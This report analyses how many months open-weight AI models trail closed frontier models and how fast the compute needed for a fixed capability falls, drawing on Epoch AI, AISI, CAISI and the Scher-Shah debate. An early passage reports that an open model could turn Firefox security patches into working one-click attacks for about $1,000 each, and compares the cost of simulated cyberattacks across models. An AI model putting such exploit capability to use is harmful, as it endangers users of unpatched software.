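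By October, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was GLM-5.3, which matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. This lag is at the upper end of AISI's range, but the two figures come from different tests and models, so they can't show whether the lag grew over the summer. Despite this lag, GLM-5.3 could already help attackers seriously harm people using unpatched browsers. Mozilla publishes the code for Firefox security fixes before users receive the update, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

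AISI's comparisons give every model the same number of tokens, but the price of those tokens differs between models. At list prices, one full run of the simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could try about seventy times with DeepSeek's model for the price of one attempt with Anthropic's. Repeated attempts won't help with a step the model can't perform, but where success depends on luck, the cheaper model is closer to the frontier than its lag suggests.

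The lag is no shorter on a task that has little to do with computing. Epoch AI showed models 60 photographs of people's progress assembling three pieces of IKEA furniture and asked questions that required visual and spatial reasoning. The best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. If scores had risen evenly, a seven-month lag would have meant a gap of about 36 percentage points. The test is small, but chance would be unlikely to explain a gap that large.

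### Familiar tests and unseen ones

Most benchmarks are public, so developers can train on similar problems, or even accidentally on the questions themselves. This needn't affect the lag if everyone does it equally, but Epoch AI warns that open-weight developers may do it more. Lambert reports many complaints about Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 in particular. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own mix of benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch largely to the benchmarks and partly to Anthropic's better tools.

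Open-weight models lag further behind on benchmarks with private questions. Across 17 benchmarks in spring 2026, they trailed by roughly eight to ten months where the questions were private and four to six months where they were public, so public tests appear to understate the lag by almost a factor of two. These figures are rough because they rest on about 110 instances of open-weight models catching up and on case-by-case decisions about which instances to count.

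The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's counterpart to AISI, found an even larger difference for one model. DeepSeek's own results put DeepSeek V4 Pro level with models released about two months earlier. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks, two of them with unpublished questions, and found it about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, so it could not have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. A second CAISI evaluation, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), puts that model level with GPT-5.2, a lag of six months.

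The table collects the lags that different evaluators found for these two models.

| Evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own results | About 2 months | 2 months or less (coding) |
| yaroslavvb, from the Artificial Analysis Index | 2.2 months | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 months | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated attack | About 7 months or more | Almost 7 months |
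| CAISI, overall ability | 8 months | 6 months |

For both models, developers' own figures imply shorter lags than independent tests with unpublished or very long tasks. CAISI's results for the two models are not fully comparable, because its published scores for GLM-5.2 leave out ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly.

CAISI's software tests come closest to isolating the effect of familiarity. SWE-Bench Verified is a public test in which models fix reported faults in well-known programs. In PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, they rewrite a program in another language. GPT-5.5 scores about the same on both, with 81% on the public test and 78% on the private one. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 74% and 44%, so its gap to GPT-5.5 grows from 7 points to 34.

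Closed models also score lower on PortBench than on the public test. GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from OpenAI, drops as steeply as DeepSeek, from 73% to 41%, and Claude Opus 4.6 falls from 79% to 60%. So DeepSeek's drop doesn't necessarily mean that it trained for the public test. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, whoever made them. Even among public tests, the gap between models varies with difficulty. On CAISI's public collection of 285 hacking challenges, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 71% to an estimated 32%, while on a public set of school mathematics problems the scores were 100% and 97%. Some of the difference between public and private lags therefore comes from old, easy public tests on which every good model now scores near the top.

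Which explanation is right hardly matters for estimating the lag. The score makes a follower look closer to the frontier than it is, whether the follower trained for the test or the test had become too easy. The explanation matters more for judging the developers, and CAISI's data don't justify singling out DeepSeek.

CAISI's overall scale shows a gap that familiar tests can miss. Every 200 points on the scale triples the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times as high. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

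### When a test overstates the lag

Some errors make open-weight models look further behind than they are. Companies other than the developer also run these models for customers, and they may introduce a fault or compress the model too far. People who run private benchmarks often use these hosts because they don't want to send secret questions to the developer. If the hosted copy is slightly broken, the measured lag will be too long, mainly on private tests, where the lag already looks longest.

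Unlike AISI, which used outside hosts, CAISI avoided the problem by downloading the weights and running both models on servers it rented. As a check, it then reproduced the developers' published scores on a set of graduate-level science questions. This makes faulty hosting an unlikely explanation for the six- and eight-month gaps it found, although short science questions might not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks.

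Scores also depend on how a model is prompted. On CAISI's mathematics tests, GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower without the prompt wording that Z.ai recommends. AISI says it made no special effort to maximize the performance of open-weight models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

Leading developers may also have more access to private test questions. To test a closed model, an evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's servers, while an open-weight model can run on the evaluator's own machines. CAISI describes the ARC-AGI-2 questions as only "semi-private" because a few outside companies may have seen them. Any such leak would make the followers look further behind than they are. No one has measured these effects well enough to subtract them from the lag, but they would have to be large to reduce it from CAISI's eight months to the two that DeepSeek's own results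 imply.

### Whose lag is it?

Nearly all of these figures are for open-weight models, whose developers are not always short of compute. Epoch AI's first study found that the gap closed in 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By Epoch AI's estimates, Meta used more compute to train Llama (3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP) than Anthropic used to train Claude (2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP).

The averages also describe only the best follower on each date. When several labs compete for that position, the best follower's lag will be shorter than most of the others', partly through skill and partly through luck. For example, Z.ai released GLM-5 in February 2026, two weeks after Moonshot released Kimi K2.5. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on the ECI, a level the frontier had passed in April 2025 with OpenAI's o3, so its lag was about ten months by estimated scores. Epoch AI's average never included GLM-5 because Kimi K2.5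 was already ahead of it.

Epoch AI also reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year or less. It had not updated this finding by late November 2026. The finding isn't evidence about what small developers can train, because it concerns only the computing power needed to run a model, and training one can take thousands of times as much. A company with enormous data centres can train a small model at great expense and give it away to people who can run it on a good home computer but couldn't have trained it.

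### From months to compute

The earlier formula, lag = ln *R* / ln(*ga*), also turns a lag into a ratio of effective compute. Solving it for the leader's advantage, *R*, gives

*R* = (*ga*)^lag,

with the lag in years. Four months are a third of a year, so if effective compute grows fifteenfold a year (*g* = 5, *a* = 3), the advantage is the cube root of 15, or about 2.5. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, effective compute grows fiftyfold and the advantage is about 3.7. Both are far below ten, the ratio that usually separates compute-poor labs from the leaders.

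The last column of the table shows how much algorithmic progress would make each lag consistent with a tenfold advantage, if the leader's training compute grows fivefold a year.

| Lag | Advantage if *ga* = 15 | Advantage if *ga* = 50 | Value of *a* needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 months | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2,000 |
| 4 months | 2.5 | 3.7 | 200 |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 7.1 | 20 |
| 8 months | 6.1 | 13.6 | 6 |
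| 10 months | 9.5 | 26 | 3 |

A four-month lag would require algorithms to improve two-hundredfold a year, well outside the threefold to sixtyfold range that Barnett cites. A six-month lag would require a twentyfold improvement, which is high but within the range, and an eight-month lag only about sixfold. An error in measuring the lag could therefore explain the whole discrepancy. Epoch AI's own data show a six-month lag under the stricter rule for counting models as matched, and CAISI's tests show six to eight months.

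Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about eleven times as much as Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. Leaders' real advantage in training compute might be less than tenfold, since they spend much of their hardware on experiments and on serving customers, but the few available estimates don't support that. Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 almost six months after GPT-5's release, by which time OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

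A third possibility is that followers get more out of each operation. The formula assumes that everyone has the same methods, but a lab that trains on a leader's outputs, or wastes less of its compute, would have a shorter lag than the formula predicts from its compute. Compute and ability can also be only loosely connected. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5, but Grok 4 scored 2.6 points lower than GPT-5 and came out only a month earlier.

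If leaders hold back finished models for longer than followers do, the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates, and the leaders' advantage is larger. An extra two months would raise the advantage implied by a six-month lag from 3.9-fold to 6.1-fold at fifteenfold yearly growth, and from 7.1-fold to 13.6-fold at fiftyfold yearly growth.

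## How fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls

Barnett cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The lowest and highest estimates come from studies that covered different periods and used different methods. The threefold figure is based on how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023, and the sixtyfold figure on how much compute models needed to reach given test scores between 2023 and 2025. Researchers inferred both figures from models that companies had already released instead of running experiments.

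### Two ways to estimate the rate

In the simpler method, a researcher picks a score, say 40 on some index, and selects the first model to reach it, then each later model that reached it with less training compute than all the previous ones. The researcher plots these models' compute on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fits a line. The slope of that line is the catch-up rate. If the line falls from 10²⁵ FLOP one January to 10²⁴ the next, the rate is tenfold a year.

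This method needs no theory of how compute turns into ability, and it measures what a follower wants to know. Its main problem is a shortage of models. A trend line may be fitted to only two or three models released within weeks of each other, and the researcher then has to extrapolate the slope to a full year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an extreme case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and took about a fifth of the compute. A fivefold fall every month would be a 244-million-fold fall over a year. Methods did not improve that fast, and xAI much more likely used more compute than it needed.

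The other method fits an equation that relates capability to compute and date, using all the models at once. It includes models that never set a record, so one odd model affects the result less. But if the equation is wrong, the estimated rate will be wrong too.

### Threefold a year up to 2023

Ho et al. (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used an equation of this kind for models released between 2012 and 2023. It extends the scaling law for loss:

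*L* = *E* + *A*/(*pN*)^α + *B*/(*qD*)^β

Here *L* is the loss, *E* is the part of the loss that no model can remove, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training text. The constants *A*, *B*, α and β come from the fit. The factors *p* and *q* describe how efficiently a model uses its parameters and its text, and both grow exponentially with the calendar year. When *q* doubles, a developer gets the same benefit from half as much text.

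Ho et al. estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, so it fell by a little under threefold a year. They also found that growth in compute had contributed more to performance than better algorithms had. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the sample as 231 models and the halving time as 8.4 months.

Threefold a year became the standard figure, and policy documents still use numbers close to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two- to sixfold a year, citing a 2024 study. The threefold estimate is very uncertain. A table from Epoch AI gives it a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64, which is wider than the interval first published because it uses updated data. The upper end is higher than Scher's sixtyfold. The estimate also covers only pre-training, and its data stop before reasoning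 training became common.

### Are all developers equally good?

In Ho et al.'s equation, *p* and *q* depend only on the year, so every developer has equally good methods at any given time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that this would rule out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in 2025, or xAI having better ones than academic groups.

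Such differences would average out if they were unrelated to scale, but they are probably related to it. If the developers with the best methods also train on the most text, their models do well for both reasons. The data include only the amount of text, so the fit overstates the effect of text and understates algorithmic progress. The opposite error is possible if a company with very good methods is already ahead with a modest dataset and sees no reason to collect a larger one. The fit would then understate the effect of text and overstate the rate of algorithmic progress.

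Whitfill tested the size of the problem on simulated data in which the true gain in how efficiently models use text was 45% a year. The method estimated a gain of 16.5% a year when quality and dataset size had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much developers differ, which Whitfill had to assume.

One comparison suggests that Ho et al. overestimated the rate of progress. They estimated β, the exponent on data, at about 0.04, while experiments that hold the methods fixed put it at about 0.37. They divide by β to calculate the rate of progress in using data, so a β nine times too small would make that rate nine times too high. Because this is an exponential growth rate, correcting it would reduce a threefold yearly improvement to about 13% a year (ln 3 ÷ 9 ≈ 0.12).

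Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho et al. attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their data. Anson Ho, the first author, has since called the objection potentially devastating. A rate as low as 13% a year is hard to believe, though. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released about five years later. The two used the same amount of training compute, but gpt-oss-20b does substantially better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The gap implies progress of two- to fivefold a year, whereas progress of 13% a year would less than double a developer's effective compute over five years.

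### Twelve Llama models

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces loss with capability, so it can draw on test scores and newer models. Its equation is

*C* = *k* log *F* + *b*

where *C* is a model's capability and *F* its training compute. The slope *k* gives the capability that extra compute buys, and *b* stands for the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δ*b*/*k*). The paper uses its own scale for *C*, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

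It is hard to separate *k* from *b* because newer models tend to have both more compute and better methods. The researchers, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, looked for families of models that a developer had trained with the same recipe at different sizes. Within such a family, *b* stays the same, so any difference in capability must come from compute. They found enough data for three families, Meta's Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, each with four models. The slope they apply to the whole industry is therefore based on twelve models.

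The average slope was 0.168. When *b* was calculated with this slope for every model at the frontier of capability, it rose by 0.297 a year. The central estimate is therefore that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

The estimated fall in compute depends heavily on which model family is used to calculate it. Using only the first Llama family gives a fivefold fall, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold, with 95% intervals that together run from 1 to 50. Llama 3.1 models gained less from extra compute, so the equation attributes more of the industry's improvement to better software. The researchers distrusted the Llama 3.1 figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

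Other reasonable choices also change the estimate. Adding distilled models, which the main analysis leaves out, lowers it slightly to fivefold. Estimating *k* from all models at once lowers it to 2.7-fold, but this probably understates progress because the slope for compute then includes some of the improvement in methods. A plain regression on compute and date gives twentyfold, with an interval of 7 to 40, but has the original problem of separating the effects of the two.

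The same equation gives a rough estimate for a follower with flat compute. Better software alone would add about 0.3 units of capability a year, while the frontier rose by 0.55. The follower would therefore advance at a little over half the leaders' speed, close to the 55% that Fogelson and colleagues calculated. But the follower's gain could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so it might fall far behind or almost keep pace.

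In an appendix, the researchers checked their result by drawing lines through models of similar capability. They divided the capability scale into overlapping bands 0.3 units wide and, in each, looked for later models that needed less compute than the first. In the ten bands with enough models, the compute needed fell between twofold and 400-fold a year, with a median of about tenfold. The two largest values, 300 and 400, come from neighbouring bands that share two-thirds of their width, so they may largely reflect the same few models. The researchers consider this check less reliable than their main method because it uses so little data.

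### Sixteenfold or sixtyfold?

Aaron Scher disagrees with that ranking of the methods. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he makes line-fitting the main method. He points out that the appendix check used more models than the twelve behind the slope *k*. He also sees no reason to exclude distilled models, since a developer trying to match an existing model can learn from its outputs.

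Scher measured ability with the Artificial Analysis Index, which averaged ten benchmarks at the time. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database, using only estimates that Epoch AI rates as "confident" or "likely". He set thresholds every five points on the index and drew a line through the record-setting models at each. These are the results for every threshold with at least two record-setting models.

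| Index score | Yearly fall in compute | Record-setting models | Period |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 16× | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 |
| 10 | 70× | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 |
| 15 | 11× | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 20 | 9× | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 |
| 25 | 210× | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 |
| 30 | 17× | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 |
| 35 | 26× | 5 | January to September 2025 |
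| 40 | 16× | 6 | January to September 2025 |
| 45 | 30,000× | 6 | February to September 2025 |
| 50 | 2× | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 55 | 11× | 2 | August to September 2025 |
| 60 | 6× | 2 | August to September 2025 |

The median fall in required compute is sixteenfold a year. Scher's headline figure is a weighted average of the slopes on a logarithmic scale. He weighted each threshold by how much he trusted it and gave no weight to scores of 50 and above. The result was 57-fold a year, which he rounds to 60.

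The higher figure depends heavily on the 45-point threshold. Without it, the same weights give about 25-fold, while the median stays at 16-fold. The trend for that threshold begins with Grok 3 in February 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same threshold about a week later with far less compute, and Scher accepts that methods had not improved by an order of magnitude in a week. The rate for the 10-point threshold is even more sensitive to individual models, because only three set records there. Removing one of them can change the rate to 1.2-fold or to ten-million-fold, depending on which one.

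The lines for the lowest thresholds have a different flaw, because they all start with GPT-4, which scored 21.5 points and is the first model in the data to pass 5, 10, 15 or 20. GPT-3.5 Turbo came out earlier and scored 8.3, but it has no compute estimate. The line for 5 points therefore starts from the compute used for a much stronger model than that score requires, which makes the fall look steeper than it was.

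Most of the other data selections Scher tried gave rates between tenfold and a hundredfold a year. After taking earlier research into account, he is more cautious than his title and expects about twentyfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 18 trillion tokens. It took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, using the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token and adding 10% for post-training. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months later and did better with about 7.8 × 10²³ FLOP, an elevenfold saving. At the headline rate, a saving of that size should take 7.1 months.

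Both models come from the same company, so the saving can't be explained by one developer using compute more efficiently than another. But Scher chose the pair partly because both were near the frontier of compute efficiency, so the comparison shows that such a rapid fall is possible, not that it is typical. The newer model also benefited from reasoning training, but before post-training the two models were very close in ability on a separate set of tests, so better pre-training must explain a large part of the saving.

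### Shah's objections

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, challenged these results in the comments on Scher's post. He first argued that they came mainly from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient methods. Later models can easily improve on their efficiency. Shah suggested separate estimates for catching up with Grok or Llama and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

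Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. Shah then withdrew the claim that the two models were the main cause. He still thought the drop was large, given that it was probably due to Grok 3 alone, and said he preferred the median. He also noticed that EXAONE 4.0, a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, was important to the steep line at 25 points.

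Scher also conceded that many closed models are missing from the analysis because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and plausibly with less compute, so including it might have removed Grok 3 from the line and made the fall less steep. This matters for small developers because they want to match the best models, and several of those are missing.

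Shah's second complaint was that Scher's method gave too wide a range of rates to be reliable. Depending on the threshold and the data selected, the rates ran from 1.15-fold to 19,000-fold, and up to 2.7 × 10¹⁶-fold when Scher included Grok 4. Scher replied that he would not defend any exact figure, but that even the low results were mostly above the threefold rate he used to believe in.

Two further objections, if they are right, mean that the true rate is lower than the measured one. Newer developers may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks, and test questions may leak into training data over time. Scher accepted both as important limitations, but neither Scher nor the critic who raised them estimated the size of the effect.

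They disagreed more about reasoning models. Shah argued that training compute used to be a good measure of what a developer spends to reach a given level of ability. A reasoning model shifts part of that cost from training to use, because it writes out long working each time it answers. The newer Qwen model took about a tenth as much compute to train as the older one. By Scher's estimates, it writes seven times as much on the Artificial Analysis Index, and running the index costs about $38 with it, compared with about $3.40 with the older model.

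Scher considers running costs less important for dangerous capabilities. He cites a study in which a language model developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each, and someone willing to pay that might not mind paying several times more. Shah answered that most models are not yet that dangerous, and that running costs do matter for ordinary paid work. The two positions are compatible because Scher is thinking about who can build a dangerous model, not who can run a business selling a useful one, which is Shah's concern. A start-up that hopes to compete with OpenAI has to pay for both training and running its model.

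By the end they mostly agreed. Shah thought 16- to 26-fold seemed reasonable, if perhaps slightly high, as the rate at which the compute needed for a given benchmark score falls. He also agreed that threefold was too low for catch-up progress.

### An ungraded forecast

The exchange produced two testable forecasts. On 29 September 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which scored 65.9 on the Artificial Analysis Index after an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. Both men predicted the least training compute that any model would have needed to score 65 by 29 September 2026.

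| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied yearly fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20× |
| Shah | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 1 × 10²⁴ | 13× |

Training a model with 3 billion active parameters on 17 trillion tokens would use Shah's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than a quarter of the pre-training compute of Arcee's Trinity Large. Shah warned that this target would probably overstate what he considers real catch-up progress, because of the problems with benchmarks and reasoning models.

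The date has passed, but nobody appears to have graded the forecasts in public. The index has changed too much for anyone to do it simply. Version 4.0 lowered the top scores from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat reported. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three tests, removed another and gave more weight to agentic work. On the version that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced in August, the leading model, Claude Opus 5, scored 63, so no model, whatever its training compute, had reached a score of 65 on that version. Two more versions followed in September, and the index has since moved to version 5.0.1.

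A fair grade would require running the ten tests from 2025 on the small models of 2026. Newer versions of the tests measure different skills, so looking up DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on one and finding the cheapest model that matches it would be easier but would answer a different question.

Either way, the grader would need good compute estimates for small and often obscure models. The forecast depends on the single lowest figure, so one bad estimate could decide the outcome. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave rates around 200-fold because Epoch AI's database had the wrong compute for a couple of small models, including Aya Expanse 8B.

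### What prices add

Companies publish their prices even when they keep their training secret, so prices can be used in place of the missing compute figures. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and calculated the cost of running each model through an entire benchmark. Using the total cost addresses Shah's point about reasoning, because the total is higher for a model that writes ten times as much, even if each token is cheap.

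They then fitted an equation that predicts the logarithm of that cost from the model's score and the date. Among the models that offered the best score for the money, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. Prices per token seem to fall much faster, by about 82-fold a year in Scher's own calculation, but they don't reflect that answers are getting longer.

Competition, better chips and better algorithms can all lower prices. To reduce the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can host these, so no seller can charge much above cost. They then divided by the rate at which hardware gets cheaper and attributed the remaining price fall, about threefold a year, to better algorithms.

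The rate varies widely around the average. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest. The data for SWE-bench Verified cover so few models that they are consistent even with no progress.

The threefold result from Gundlach and colleagues does not directly support the threefold figure of Ho et al., because it measures the cost of using a model, while Ho et al. measured the compute needed to train one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists both alongside Dario Amodei's guess of about fourfold a year, and notes that all three imply halving times between six and eight months. But training compute and the cost of use can move in opposite directions. A company can make a model cheaper to use by training a smaller network on much more text, which may raise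 its training compute. The price data are therefore only weak evidence that a small developer could train such a model.

### How much to believe

In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that his personal best guess was that the compute needed for a fixed capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times. Unlike the older threefold estimate, his includes gains from post-training. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" but thinks it unlikely that such different approaches would all show several-fold yearly gains by coincidence. However, the approaches are not fully independent, because most use Epoch AI's compute estimates and many of the same models.

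Ho also questions his own figure of tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's methods would be about a million times as efficient. The two designs do not look different enough to explain that. Better training data could account for much of the gain, as could methods whose benefits grow with scale. If such methods do account for it, efficiency would improve more slowly for a small developer than for the industry as a whole.

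No newer measurement has narrowed the range. *AI software progress*, Epoch AI's running list of its work on the subject, includes no new estimate of the rate since Ho's. In October, Tadepalli found that estimates of the rate still differed by an order of magnitude. He studied whether AI systems that do AI research could make progress accelerate by itself, and found that knowing this rate would settle 45% of the uncertainty, more than all his other inputs combined.

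The evidence since 2023 best fits a five- to twentyfold yearly fall in the compute a developer needs to match a past benchmark score. The threefold estimate describes an earlier period and leaves out post-training, while the sixtyfold estimate depends too much on Grok 3 and a few other unusual models. A developer with a tenth of the compute used to train a given model would wait about 17 months to match it if the yearly fall is fivefold, and about nine months if it is twentyfold.

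The top of that range would also explain how followers with a tenth of the leaders' compute can stay only six months behind, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the same releases can produce both the rate and the lag. Suppose the leader's compute grows fivefold a year and a follower always has a tenth of it. When the follower matches a model the leader trained six months earlier, it uses a little under a quarter of the compute the leader used. A line drawn through the compute of those two models falls twentyfold a year.

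| What the estimate measures | Source | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Pre-training compute for a given loss, 2012–2023 | Ho et al. | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Training compute for a given capability, slope from Llama models | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 1–50 |
| Training compute for a given capability, plain regression | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 20 | 7–40 |
| Least compute to reach a band of capability | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 10 (median) | 2–400 |
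| Least compute to reach an index score, 2023–2025 | Scher | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | 2–30,000 |
| Overall judgement of catch-up progress | Scher | 20 | 2–200 |
| Overall judgement, including post-training | Ho, for Epoch AI | 10 | 2–50 |
| Price of a given benchmark score, 2024–2025 | Gundlach and colleagues | 5–10 | 1.7–31 by score band |
| Price for open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware | Gundlach and colleagues | 3 | Not stated |

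## What separates developers: compute, shared methods or secrets

A yearly rate of algorithmic progress measures what has become possible somewhere in the industry, but not which developers can do it. If the efficiency gains come from published methods, small developers such as Arcee and Ai2 can use those methods as soon as they read about them. If the gains come from data and techniques that companies keep secret, small developers may wait years for gains that the industry-wide rate already includes. If the leaders are ahead mainly because of their hardware, a small developer could not catch up even if it knew all their methods.

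Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, try to separate the effects of compute, shared methods and proprietary methods statistically. They conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, while shared and proprietary methods matter much more for small, cheap models. The frontier result, which would be discouraging for developers hoping to keep up with the leaders on a small budget, depends on an estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute that is almost certainly too high.

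### One equation for 809 models

The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, all with scores on MMLU-Pro, the test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Most scores come from a leaderboard the model-sharing site Hugging Face ran for open-weight models. The researchers added closed models from other sources and calculated training compute as six operations per parameter per token.

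Many of the 809 models are adaptations of other models rather than separate training runs. Anyone could download a model, fine-tune it and submit the result to the leaderboard, where 770 entries derive from 211 base models. Each adaptation is assigned the token count of the model it came from.

The equation is

ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = β₀ + β log₁₀ *c* + δ + ν + ε

where *y* is a model's score after a correction for lucky guesses, *c* is its training compute and β₀ is a constant. The left side is the log-odds of a right answer. The slope β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score of 50% to 69%.

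Shared progress, δ, has one value for all models released in the same period, and the study has three periods of nine to twelve months. The company effect, ν, or "secret sauce", has one value for each of ten major developers. All other developers fall into three groups according to how much compute their models use on average, and the group with the smallest models is the baseline. The remainder, ε, covers anything peculiar to a single model, including errors in the data.

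The equation in Ho et al. assumed that everyone had equally good methods. Mertens and colleagues instead give each developer its own ν, which answers part of Whitfill's objection to Ho et al.

Any of these effects can be converted into an equivalent increase in compute. After controlling for compute and developer, models from the last period scored 0.692 higher in log-odds than models from the first. The slope is 0.789 log-odds per tenfold increase in compute, so the gain equals 0.692 ÷ 0.789 = 0.877 tenfold increases. Since 10^0.877 is about 7.5, shared progress raised scores as much as using about 7.5 times the compute.

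### Dividing the credit

Large companies tend to train large models, so a high score could reflect either the compute or the company. The credit each factor gets depends on which one goes into the equation first. Suppose compute alone explains 40% of the variation in scores, company alone explains 30%, and both together explain 50%. If compute goes first, it gets 40 percentage points and company gets the remaining 10. If company goes first, it gets 30 and compute gets 20. A Shapley decomposition averages over all orders, which gives compute 30 points and company 20.

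Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation, company effects about 18% and shared progress about 3%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. When Mertens and colleagues analyzed only the 122 models from major developers, compute's share rose to 45%.

These percentages measure how much each factor contributes to the differences between models in the sample, so they depend on which models are included. Compute accounts for a large share partly because it varies so much, with models at the 95th percentile using 1,321 times as much as those at the 5th. Shared progress accounts for a small share because the sample covers only two and a half years. A method that everyone adopts at once could be enormously valuable and still explain almost none of the difference between two models released in the same month.

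### How much compute did GPT-4.5 take?

The 80 to 90% figure comes from a different calculation, which compares the best models of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30% and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85%. In the study's data, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute. The researchers add up the estimated contributions to each model's score and find that compute's share rose from 77% to 88%.

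The improvement is 2.5 points of log-odds. Compute added 2.9 points, shared progress 0.7, and the difference between the two companies 0.3. Together these exceed the improvement, so the equation gives GPT-4.5 a model effect 1.3 points lower than Llama's. GPT-4.5 therefore appears to have been unusually inefficient for an OpenAI model.

A more likely explanation is that the compute figure is wrong. The study puts GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. OpenAI has not published the number, so the researchers took estimates for closed models from LifeArchitect.ai, a site run by Alan D. Thompson (not the Thompson who co-wrote the study). He estimates how many parameters a model has, then uses a typical ratio of tokens to parameters as a starting point for estimating how much text it was trained on.

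Epoch AI instead estimated the hardware, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It thinks OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that, which gives a total of 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Even 100,000 chips running at full speed for 165 days would have reached only 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

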